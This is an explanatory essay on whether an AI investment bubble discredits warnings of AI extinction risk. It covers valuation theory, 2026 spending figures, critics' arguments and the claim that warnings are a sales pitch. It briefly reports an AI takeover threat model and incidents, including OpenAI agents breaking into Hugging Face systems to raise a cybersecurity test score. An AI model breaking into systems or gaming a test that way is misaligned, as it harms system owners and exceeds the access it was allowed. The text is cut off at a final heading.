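# Does an AI investment bubble undermine claims of AI risk?

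## Bubbles, AI risk claims and the scale of the AI boom

The AI boom is the surge of investment in artificial intelligence that followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By late 2026 five American companies were on course to spend more than $800 billion in a single year, largely on data centres and specialised chips, and many investors, economists and heads of AI companies had called the boom a bubble. Over the same years some AI researchers and executives warned that future AI systems could cause human extinction. In May 2023 several hundred of them signed a one-sentence statement, published by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, that ranked this danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics argue that if AI is a bubble, these warnings are hype.

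The argument usually turns up as a remark and not as a worked-out case. Written out, it has five steps:

1. AI is a speculative bubble: investors are paying far more for AI companies than future profits can justify.
2. Investors pay those prices because they believe exaggerated claims about what AI can do, or soon will.
3. So AI is much less capable than its makers claim, and will stay that way for a long time.
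4. Warnings of catastrophe assume the same exaggerated abilities.
5. So the warnings are hype, and nobody needs to act on them.

Step 2 moves from finance to technology, and step 4 moves from technology to danger. Someone can accept step 1 and still reject either of these steps.

The first half is easy to find in print. In *AI's double bubble trouble*, John Thornhill (2025), innovation editor of the Financial Times, listed the banks and institutions that were comparing share prices with those of the dot-com years and wrote that the implicit message "is that AI is overhyped". The five-step argument likewise treats a bubble as evidence that the technology is weak, but other writers reason in the opposite direction. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, from December 2025, starts from the claim that marketing has "vastly overrated" current AI and concludes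 that this has caused a bubble. Either inference may be sound, but a critic who uses both needs independent evidence of either the bubble or the technology's weakness, or the case is circular.

### What makes a boom a bubble

A speculative bubble is a period in which asset prices rise well above their fundamental value. A sharp fall usually follows. An asset's fundamental value is the income it will produce, discounted to today. Future income is discounted because people prefer money now to money later. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year will pay about $4.55 today for $5 due in one year, and about $4.13 for $5 due in two.

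Take a share that will pay its owner $5 next year and the same sum every year after that, for ever. All those discounted payments add up to $50, which is $5 divided by 0.10. If the payments grow at a steady rate, the formula becomes:

value = next year's payment ÷ (required return − growth rate)

If payments grow by 5% a year, the share is worth 5 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $100. If they grow by 8%, it is worth $250. If investors expect 8% and pay $250, but growth turns out to be 5%, they have paid two and a half times the fundamental value. Once they realise this, the price should drop by about 60%, even though the company's payments still rise every year.

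Whether prices are a bubble depends here on three percentage points of future growth, which nobody can observe. Eugene Fama, the University of Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics for work on asset prices, defined a bubble in his Nobel lecture as "an irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and said he knew of no reliable evidence that anyone can predict such declines. If investors could tell that a price was about to collapse, they would sell at once and it would collapse today. *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, makes the same point about an AI crash, which would already be happening if it were fully predictable. Fama thinks people identify bubbles only in hindsight, when they remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest.

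Another difficulty he had in mind is that nobody can observe the return investors require, either. In the example, a price of $250 looks absurd to someone who assumes a required return of 10% and growth of 5%. But if investors are content with 7%, the same share with the same growth is worth 5 ÷ (0.07 − 0.05), or $250. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem, because any test of whether a price is right is also a test of the tester's model of value.

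The objection is strong against anyone who claims to know when AI shares will fall, but weaker against someone who says only that today's prices require growth that few companies have ever sustained, because that is a judgement of probability and open to ordinary argument. Robert Shiller, who shared the Nobel prize with Fama, found that share prices swing much more than later dividends can explain. Fama's point still means that step 1 is at best probable in advance, and the parts of the five-step argument that depend on it can be no more certain.

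A hype cycle concerns expectations, not prices. In the version the consultancy Gartner popularized, people expect too much of a new technology, early products disappoint them, and real adoption follows more gradually. So a technology can be at the height of its hype and still end up in everyday use.

### Overpriced, overbuilt or overstated

People who say "AI bubble" may mean that AI shares cost too much, that companies have built too many data centres, or that the technology can do less than its sellers say. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

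The evidence for overpricing is in company accounts. Thornhill's examples from October 2025 were Palantir and OpenAI. Shares in Palantir, a data and AI company, cost 225 times its forecast annual profit per share, the highest ratio in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in a year when it was on course to burn $8.5 billion in cash. Such prices could be right only if profits grew enormously.

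AI companies have overbuilt if customers never pay enough to cover the cost of the buildings and chips. The investor Harris Kupperman estimated in August 2025 that the AI industry would need revenue of $160 billion a year, more than ten times its level at the time, for at least a decade to break even on what companies had spent in 2025. A few months later, as Transformer reported, he doubled the figure to at least $320 billion because he had come to think that data centres go out of date faster. The estimate is rough, since changing one assumption doubled it, but how long the equipment lasts does matter. According to the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren, whom Thornhill cites, about a third of AI capital spending goes on short-lived equipment such as graphics processors, which stay useful for the most advanced work for about three years. AI companies therefore have less time to earn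 back that spending than railway companies, which could wait decades.

Suppliers may also be counting the same customers twice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised this risk at a public event in November 2026, saying that many hardware suppliers are planning around the same few buyers (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). If one of those buyers cuts back, several suppliers lose sales at once.

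The charge of overstatement is about what AI systems can do. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists supported it with figures on what businesses had gained from AI. Researchers at MIT had found that 95% of companies got no return from their generative AI pilot programmes, and the software company Atlassian had found that 96% of companies saw no significant gain in productivity. The economist Daron Acemoglu had estimated that AI would add only 1.1% to 1.6% to American GDP over ten years. This is decent evidence that many firms had not yet profited from the AI of 2025. It is much weaker evidence of what the best systems could do even then, because a firm can fail to profit from a capable tool for many reasons, such as untrained staff or a badly chosen task. The evidence is also old for a field that changes within months.

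Many people accept one of the charges and reject another. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, said in 2025 that AI would transform the economy and also that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money" in a bubble. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told Thornhill that "bubbles are great" because they push capital into new technology and infrastructure, and called AI "underhyped, not overhyped". The physicist and entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram thought there was "obviously" a bubble and dismissed talk of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across nearly all mental work) as "meaningless", but argued that AI could transform scientific discovery. Of the three charges, only overstatement bears directly on step 3. Showing that Palantir's shares are overpriced reveals nothing about what AI can do unless step 2 is also true.

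### The claim that AI is dangerous

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second half of the definition covers outcomes in which people survive but can never recover, such as permanent rule by a tyrant or by a machine. The case that AI poses such a risk is a chain of claims:

- **Capability.** It is possible to build AI systems that match or exceed people at the things that give people power over the world, such as science, planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.
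- **Unintended goals or misuse.** Such systems may pursue goals that their makers did not intend. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks right to them, and a system can learn to produce that behaviour without acquiring the aim behind it. Or the system does just what its user wants, and the user wants to do harm.
- **Loss of control.** The people in charge may fail to notice the problem in time, or may be unable to correct the system or shut it down.

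Catastrophe requires all three links to hold, so its probability is the product of the links' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier links holding. Someone who gives each link an even chance would put the probability of catastrophe at one in eight. If a persuasive article about AI hype leads that person to halve the probability of the first link, the total falls to one in sixteen. Many people would still want precautions against a one-in-sixteen chance of extinction. These numbers are only illustrative, and estimates for each link vary enormously.

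The five-step argument is an objection to the capability link. How soon that link might hold also matters, and official bodies have so far been cautious. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) reported early signs that developers were using advanced AI to help build its successors, but said that "fully autonomous recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves without human help, "remained unproven".

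Existential risk is different from the harm that AI already does. In June 2026 fake images of Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, in a fist fight with the politician Nigel Farage spread on X, and the Bank has struggled to trace where they came from. The same committee warned that AI models are getting better at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and described a severe scenario in which banks and their suppliers fail to keep up and the risk of a system-wide cyber event rises. Such an event would be very bad, but people could recover from it. Present harms support the existential claim only partly. They show that misuse happens and that defences can lag, but faking a photograph does not require a system that anyone has lost control of. Many critics who think talk of extinction is hype still take deepfakes and cyber attacks seriously. In steps 4 and 5, "warnings" means warnings of catastrophe.

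### How big the boom is

The companies that spend most on AI gave new figures in October 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up their expected capital spending for the year and got as much as $828 billion:

| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion | negative |
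| Alphabet (Google's parent) | up to $205 billion | negative |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | positive |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | negative |
| SpaceX (which includes xAI) | up to $88 billion | negative |

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. The total probably overstates spending on AI somewhat, since Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets. It is still not far below the roughly $1 trillion the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year.

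Promises of future spending are larger still. By the end of October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to spend more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet alone accounted for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. Leases that have yet to begin make up $1.3 trillion of the total, and other orders make up $1.9 trillion. The total is hard to interpret because some of the leases run for 30 years, each company reports its commitments differently, and part of the money is for things other than AI, such as content deals at Amazon and Alphabet. Adding it to the $828 billion would also be a mistake, because that figure measures one year's spending by a slightly different group of companies.

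A growing share of AI investment is funded by debt. Companies around the world had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by early September, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to Bank of England figures reported in *'Not everybody always wins'* (Dina, 2026). Debt spreads losses beyond shareholders, because when a company cannot repay its loans, the losses also fall on lenders who may have thought they were taking little risk.

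Some of the people who call this a bubble run the companies at the centre of it. In 2025 Altman reportedly compared the boom to the dot-com years and agreed that investors were "overexcited about AI". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also names Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan Chase as people who acknowledged a bubble while staying optimistic about AI in general. Such an admission is better evidence when it comes from someone who needs investors' money than from a fund that profits when shares fall. According to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*, the forecasting firm Capital Economics saw "plenty of signs" in September 2026 that the bubble was in its late stages. The firm's best guess, CBS reported, was that the bubble would start to burst in 2027, though Fama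 would presumably doubt that it could know this.

The Bank of England said in its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) that share valuations "appear stretched", above all, as RTÉ quoted it, for technology companies focused on AI. The trade publication Central Banking used the stronger word "bubble" in its headline, *BoE warns of AI bubble in equity markets* (2025). By the following summer, the Bank judged that valuations had become "more stretched" on some measures, though it also attributed part of the rise in prices to good earnings.

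Not everyone with money at stake agrees. Masayoshi Son, whose investment group SoftBank has committed more than $64 billion to OpenAI, told shareholders in June 2026 that it was "blasphemy against AI" to speak of a bubble (Tangermann, 2026, *Softbank CEO Who's Invested $64 Billion in OpenAI Says It's "Blasphemy"*). Son did not rule out a crash, but he pointed out that electronics and motor companies crashed in 1929 and then grew for most of a century.

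Prices had begun to slip by the end of October. On the 30th, the companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, and AI shares fell further in November. Bailey had told the BBC at the start of October to expect "some correction of asset prices at some point", since every AI company was "currently priced to be a winner". The day before that interview, he had published an essay in which he called the risks of the most advanced AI models "real and increasingly significant" and argued that society must keep the ability to intervene. He therefore accepts something close to step 1 but rejects step 5, at least for the dangers that concern a central bank.

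## The view that the bubble discredits the warnings

Investors in AI and people who warn of catastrophe both assume that AI is, or soon will be, vastly capable. Critics of the warnings can make a better argument from this shared assumption than from share prices. Someone who pays a high price for a stake in OpenAI is betting that AI will take over much of the work people do now, while someone who fears extinction expects AI to outdo people at science, planning and persuasion. If AI never gets much better than it is now, both are probably wrong.

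Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) noted that "doomers" and techno-optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen share the same exalted view of the technology. The newsletter Slow Boring argued that most people who reject talk of doom do so because they doubt AI will amount to as much as either camp thinks, not because they want machines to take over. Some of them expect the bubble to burst.

Critics of the shared premise usually cite weak returns. They argue that if AI could do most office work, the companies that bought it would be making money from it. Matthew Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, a 2026 article for the Law and Political Economy Project, points to several studies and surveys in which the great majority saw no return. How much this evidence should change someone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence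 is if a claim is true than if it is false. Someone might think that AI has an even chance of becoming vastly capable within ten years, and that weak returns today are three times as probable if it won't. Their odds should then go from 1:1 to 1:3, so the probability falls from 50% to 25%. That is a large drop, but not enough to dismiss the warnings as hype. To lower the probability from 50% to 1%, weak returns would have to be 99 times as probable if AI stays weak as if it becomes vastly capable. The actual ratio is far lower, because firms can take years to learn how to use a new tool. So the critics need another reason to think AI will stay weak, and most of them find it in how language models work.

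### Doubts about language models

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, argues that they are unreliable by nature. He calls them "bullshit machines", a label from the scientists Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard for their truth. In his view, a model's errors are part of its design, and better engineering won't remove them. AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, are only language models linked together or connected to tools, and he says they often repeat and amplify the errors.

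From this he infers that AI can't replace workers on a large scale. He also cites the lack of productivity gains, including a study in which AI slowed programmers down by 19%. He concludes that fears of mass job loss are "just as speculative as fears of AI-induced extinction". He expects a crisis caused by people overestimating AI, since so much of the stock market and so much debt depend on it. To show how far the industry's premise has spread, he cites Senator Bernie Sanders, a lifelong opponent of big business. Sanders published a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs, a number that came mainly from ChatGPT. A few months later he told the Senate that superintelligent AI might threaten the human race.

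Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, makes a similar case. In *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype*, McNamee (2026) asks why no business customers seem to pay more for AI than it costs to supply. He says that the promised benefits of larger models and data centres have yet to appear, and that language models "may be a dead end" because they work by probability and so will always make errors. He also accuses the industry of talking about extinction to make AI look inevitable and to escape blame, but this claim about motives would need its own evidence.

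Reluctance to rely on a system that makes mistakes is sensible, but it is mainly a customer's concern. Mistakes limit what a system can do only where they have serious consequences or are hard to spot. Suppose an AI agent succeeds at a task on one attempt in ten, each attempt is independent, and a failure has almost no consequences. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A hospital or a payroll department can't work by repeated trial and error, but someone breaking into a computer can, because they can tell whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't. Unreliability may therefore reduce AI companies' revenue much more than it reduces the danger from AI.

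Among the AI industry's real harms, McNamee's article lists recent break-ins by AI at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and at Australian government agencies. He treats them as signs of negligence and perhaps incompetence, which may be right. But breaking into computers is one of the abilities that warnings of catastrophe depend on, and a company that cannot stop its own product from doing it has a control problem, even if its profits are poor.

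Scherer's description is also dated, because models no longer only predict text. Developers still begin training that way, but by 2026 they also trained models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers and gave them tools for testing their own work. The models still make mistakes. Scherer's better argument is about how the industry spends its money. On a conference call in May, published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), he said that many computer scientists think general automation of office work needs fundamentally new breakthroughs, while the industry is spending its $7 trillion on "bigger and better chatbots". If those scientists are right, AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability) should be longer than the industry's.

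### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

Another version of the argument relies on the historical record. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), by El Louadi of the University of Tunis, replies to two works published the same year: the scenario *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that both depend on a chain of reasoning that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. In that reasoning, AI improves itself in a runaway loop (an "intelligence explosion"), becomes superintelligent, and then pursues goals that kill people. El Louadi finds no example of runaway self-improvement in the sixty years since Good wrote. He says that people still designed every major advance and that progress followed smooth curves as companies paid for more computing power.

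He then ranks AI's risks by how much evidence there is for them. In his table, "tractability" means how much people can do about a risk.

| Risk | Class | Evidence | When | Tractability | Current impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour displacement | observable | documented | immediate | high | more than 300 million jobs at risk |
| Amplified bias | observable | measured | immediate | medium | degraded knowledge in 95% of deployments |
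| Concentration of power | observable | quantified | ongoing | low | four firms control 90% of computing power |
| Misaligned superintelligence | speculative | hypothetical | 5–10 years or more | near zero | none observed |
| Recursive self-improvement | speculative | unobserved | unknown | currently intractable | none observed |

The table is a fair guide to what has already happened, but to guide priorities it would also need a column for how bad each outcome would be. Any danger without precedent automatically goes to the bottom, as nuclear war would have in a table drawn up in 1940. The line between the classes is also less clear than it looks. "Jobs at risk" is a forecast, one that Scherer considers as speculative as extinction. If language models are too unreliable to replace workers, El Louadi must drop the first of his observable harms, but if they can replace hundreds of millions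 of workers, the premise that investors share with the doomsayers is well supported.

Some of his evidence for smooth progress is weaker than it looks. He calculated his "observed" curve of model performance by putting the growth in computing power into a published formula for how performance improves. The formula is smooth, so the curve would have been smooth however the models had performed. He also notes that spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But the best models were already answering most of the questions correctly, and a model that scores about 90% can't gain another 16 points. He supports the claim that people still control every stage of improvement by quoting a review, "McKenzie et al. (2025)", that is missing from his list of references.

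El Louadi's remaining evidence is the absence of an intelligence explosion, which he says "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about catastrophe in the near term. The absence counts against anyone who expected an explosion by 2025, but the writers he is answering expected it later. If *AI 2027* were right, November 2025 would have looked much as it did, so the absence is almost as probable on their view as on his and gives little reason to favor either. El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration. Just seven months later, the Bank of England reported early signs that AI was helping to build its successors.

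He calls existential risk "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble", which sounds like a summary of the five-step argument. This seems at odds with his claim that OpenAI's valuation reflects the expected value of access to people's behavioural data, not the chance of superintelligence. If so, investors never shared the doomsayers' premise, and even a total loss on OpenAI would be weak evidence about superintelligence.

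### What the concessions leave

Scherer and McNamee both concede that AI may prove transformative, meaning that it would change the economy or society on the scale of railways or electricity. Scherer writes that a crash is likely even if AI proves "transformative in the long run". On the conference call he said it was "just not true" that a revolutionary technology and a speculative bubble contradict each other, citing American railways in the 1870s. McNamee believes that AI "may one day be transformative". In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation published by Krugman (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein likewise called the boom "probably a bubble" and AI a likely boost to productivity, "perhaps even transformational".

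These concessions are sensible, and they mean that AI can be overpriced without being weak. Scherer expects a crash mainly because many data centres depend on loans that fall due around 2029 and 2030, and AI may not earn enough by then to repay them. To an investor who requires a return of 10% a year, a payment of $100 is worth about $75 today if it arrives in three years, but only about $39 if it takes ten years. An investor who expected it in three years would therefore have paid almost twice what it was worth, and a lender who needed the money in year three might be ruined. The technology would still end up as powerful as everyone hoped, and people worried about catastrophe would have seven more years to prepare.

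*No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Scherer's longer report for the Open Markets Institute, lists a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, among the industry's failed predictions. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The forecast did miss its deadline, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Missing a deadline like that can bankrupt a company that borrowed money expecting to meet it, but it is poor evidence that the ability will never arrive.

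McNamee's explanation of the bubble doesn't depend on how capable AI is. He writes that earlier decisions by AI companies have put profit out of reach "irrespective of the quality of any company's products". Wilkins reports in *Longtime Investor Warns the AI Industry Is Set to Collapse* that McNamee had already argued in the Guardian that each big technology company needs a global monopoly in AI to justify its market value, and that they can't all have one. That could be true whether the technology is superb or useless. Danger can even be a reason to think the shares are overpriced. In *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, Marcus (2026) counted legal liability for poorly controlled agents among the reasons to doubt the valuations that AI companies were seeking. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, so he is unlikely to be citing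 the danger to promote the industry.

None of this commits Scherer or McNamee to believing that AI threatens human extinction. Railways transformed the world without anyone losing control of them, and a critic can hold that AI will matter as much as railways did and still never match people at the things that give them power over the world. But that critic is relying entirely on the doubts about language models, and the bubble adds only the modest evidence of weak returns. The doubts are worth taking seriously, because if language models are a dead end, the shortest AI timelines are wrong, and so are policies that assume superintelligence within a couple of years. The doubts still don't show that the danger is remote, since researchers may find another approach, and the boom pays for some of that search.

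### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other dangers

Critics can also object that the warnings divert limited attention from other problems. The subtitle of Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls extinction a fantasy that "distracts from the real damage AI is already doing". The science writer Philip Ball makes the complaint in the headline of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). Marcus agrees in part. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejects the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030 and says that constant attention to it has made matters worse, but he also sees many real risks from AI. Scherer applies the objection to financial risk, saying that politicians treat the danger of a crash as secondary because they believe an AI transformation is coming.

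The distraction argument is about the effect of the warnings, and it can't show that the risk is small, because a warning can be both distracting and true. If the chance of extinction is one in sixteen, the warnings justify some loss of attention to other problems, but if it is one in a million, they probably don't.

Whether talk of existential risk distracts from present harms is a question of fact. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the argument into premises. According to the argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet, all of which draws effort away from present harms. The paper finds little support for these causal claims, though it allows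 for some trade-offs. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. The paper is not from a neutral source, since Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, but Newsom's decisions are on the public record.

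Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction draw concern away from AI's present harms. The study involved 10,800 people in three online experiments, two in the United States and one in both the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which stayed higher than concern about extinction throughout. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate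 harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this difference.

This is good evidence of how a few headlines affect a reader's opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, points out that it is much weaker evidence about parliaments, funders and regulators. The best testimony about those institutions comes from Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for debunking AI hype, who is quoted in the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about distraction, both for individual opinion and for the coalitions that lobby governments. He said that since President Biden's 2023 executive order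 on AI, campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work despite being unwilling to cooperate. His judgement carries some weight because he gave up an argument that had suited his side, but it is still one person's reading of events.

Present harms are also neglected for more ordinary reasons. *Brainrot* (2026) examines why AI developers and researchers pay little attention to addiction and the loss of skills. It cites companies' commercial incentives, their focus on risks that the law already covers, and the difficulty of measuring harm to the mind. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage concentrates on tangible social harms such as misuse and misinformation, so extinction talk does not dominate it either.

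No comparable experiment tests Scherer's claim that the AI story crowds out worry about a crash, but financial officials were worried in 2026. *What Went on at This Meeting of Powerful Central Bankers* (Pearl, 2026) reports that AI came up in nearly every conversation at the European Central Bank's annual meeting in Sintra. *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that investors and policymakers at two Singapore conferences in October discussed existential and financial risks from AI together.

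Scherer's complaint fits Congress better. In June, the Senate Banking Committee received testimony from West (2026), who warned that AI was concentrating risk in the economy "whether or not the 'AI bubble' bursts". But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that an Anthropic employee's warning that AI could end humanity, viewed 142 million times on X, led members of Congress to call for new AI rules in September. Extinction clearly gets politicians' attention faster than debt does. It is less clear that it takes attention away from debt, since a politician who wants AI companies regulated for one reason may be easier to persuade of another.

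## The view that the warnings are a sales pitch

Some critics say AI companies warn about extinction because it makes them money. This is a harsher charge than saying the warnings distract people, since an honest warning can also distract. If the critics are right, the warnings would be part of the bubble, because they would help persuade investors that AI is worth its price. Motives are hard to check from outside. But in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, whose leaders often warn about AI, also sold shares to the public, campaigned for new laws and made statements that investors could sue over.

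### How a warning could sell AI

The charge borrows an idea from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, who coined the word "criti-hype" in his essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. Criti-hype is criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, tells investors that his company is building technology that is amazingly good at making people buy things, which Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta can control minds has accepted the claim made to investors and presented it as a danger. A Vice podcast applied Vinsel's word to predictions that AI will fire all the nuclear weapons or turn people into paperclips.

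Vinsel was complaining mainly about academics and journalists, who had no shares to sell. Critics of the AI companies have turned his idea against insiders, which adds a motive. Their account has three steps:

1. A warning implies power. Nobody fears extinction from a program that can't do much, so anyone who takes the warning seriously also accepts that the technology is extraordinary.
2. Power attracts money and attention. Investors pay more for a stake in it, customers want to try it, and journalists write about it.
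3. Distant dangers draw regulators away from present ones. Politicians who are worrying about superintelligence have less time for biased hiring software, and they ask the companies for advice because the companies seem to be the only people who understand the problem.

Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues for the first two steps in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He asks what could be more powerful than a technology that might end civilisation, and jokes that it "can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the pitch has become more frenzied as AI's finances have become more precarious. He writes that the risks can be real and talk of them can still be part of the sell, "intentional or not", and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

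Serazio's own research fits this account poorly. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials promote AI for tasks such as organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, we would expect companies to use it in their advertisements. Fear might still work on investors, who are buying a share of AI's future rather than help with email, so the finding weakens the claim that warnings attract customers more than the claim that they attract investment.

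Kayser-Bril (2026) states the third step most fully in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. He starts with a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where the heads of several American cigarette companies decided to keep asking for more evidence that smoking was harmful rather than directly dispute the existing evidence. Other industries copied them. He argues that AI companies do the reverse and flood the debate with dangers that have yet to appear.

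In early 2023, Kayser-Bril says, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened AI companies' profits. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed it observed one. The statement on the risk of extinction followed in May. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating its words in a speech, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. He cites as a precedent Musk's promotion of the hyperloop, a capsule-based transport system that existed only in theory, to stop a high-speed railway in California.

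Kayser-Bril shows that one event followed another, but not that the first caused the second. He also attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, but a non-profit published it. The other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, neither of whom ran an AI company. The AI Act also kept its rules on present harms despite the talk of extinction. The version that the EU adopted in 2024 covers hiring software and credit scoring, and also places duties on the makers of the most powerful general models. Together with the experiments and the Californian bills described earlier, this leaves the regulatory-distraction claim with little support.

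He is more convincing when he says the early warnings were easy to make. The May statement was a single sentence that committed its signers to nothing. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed it, but neither had signed the March letter, which asked for a pause.

His comparison with other industries is harder to interpret. He notes that even nuclear power companies, which know a lot about catastrophic risk, always played it down. If frightening the public were good for business, other dangerous industries would probably have done it already. Either AI companies found a sales strategy that tobacco, oil and nuclear firms missed, or some of the people running AI companies are worried about the technology.

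### Who warns, and what they gain

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball focuses more on authority than on money. He says the AI industry has set the terms of debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men who build machines that ordinary people can't understand. Journalists, he says, then treat these men as the obvious experts on whether the machines will kill everyone. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". This is a fair complaint about the news, because someone who trains language models knows how they behave but has no special knowledge of how governments, armies or power grids would respond to them.

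Ball adds that the industry has been so successful that its leaders now seem to believe the myth themselves. If so, they are mistaken rather than dishonest, and "sales pitch" is the wrong name for their warnings. His subtitle calls the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself", yet he lists people who told it before the industry had much to sell, among them Nick Bostrom in 2014 and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Companies did not invent the fear, though they can still exploit it.

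Many people who warn about AI risk have no stake in an AI company, or gave up a good position to speak. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to talk more freely about AI's dangers. In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable". These people can gain fame or book sales from their warnings, but not a higher share price.

Several people with far more money at stake reject the warnings. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, has publicly disputed Amodei's warnings. If fear of AI helped sell chips, Huang would have a strong reason to encourage it. Yann LeCun dismissed talk of extinction for years while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. The sales-pitch theory is therefore weak as an account of the whole industry, but more plausible for Anthropic, which presents itself to business customers as the careful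 AI company.

Even proof of a motive would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% before hearing from any company, and believes that Anthropic would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real. The warnings are then not evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 10%. They could lower it only if Anthropic were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. So a reader who was worried only because executives were worried should return to their earlier estimate, not go below it. Some evidence also doesn't depend on the motives of Amodei or anyone else who talks about it. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

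### What each side should expect

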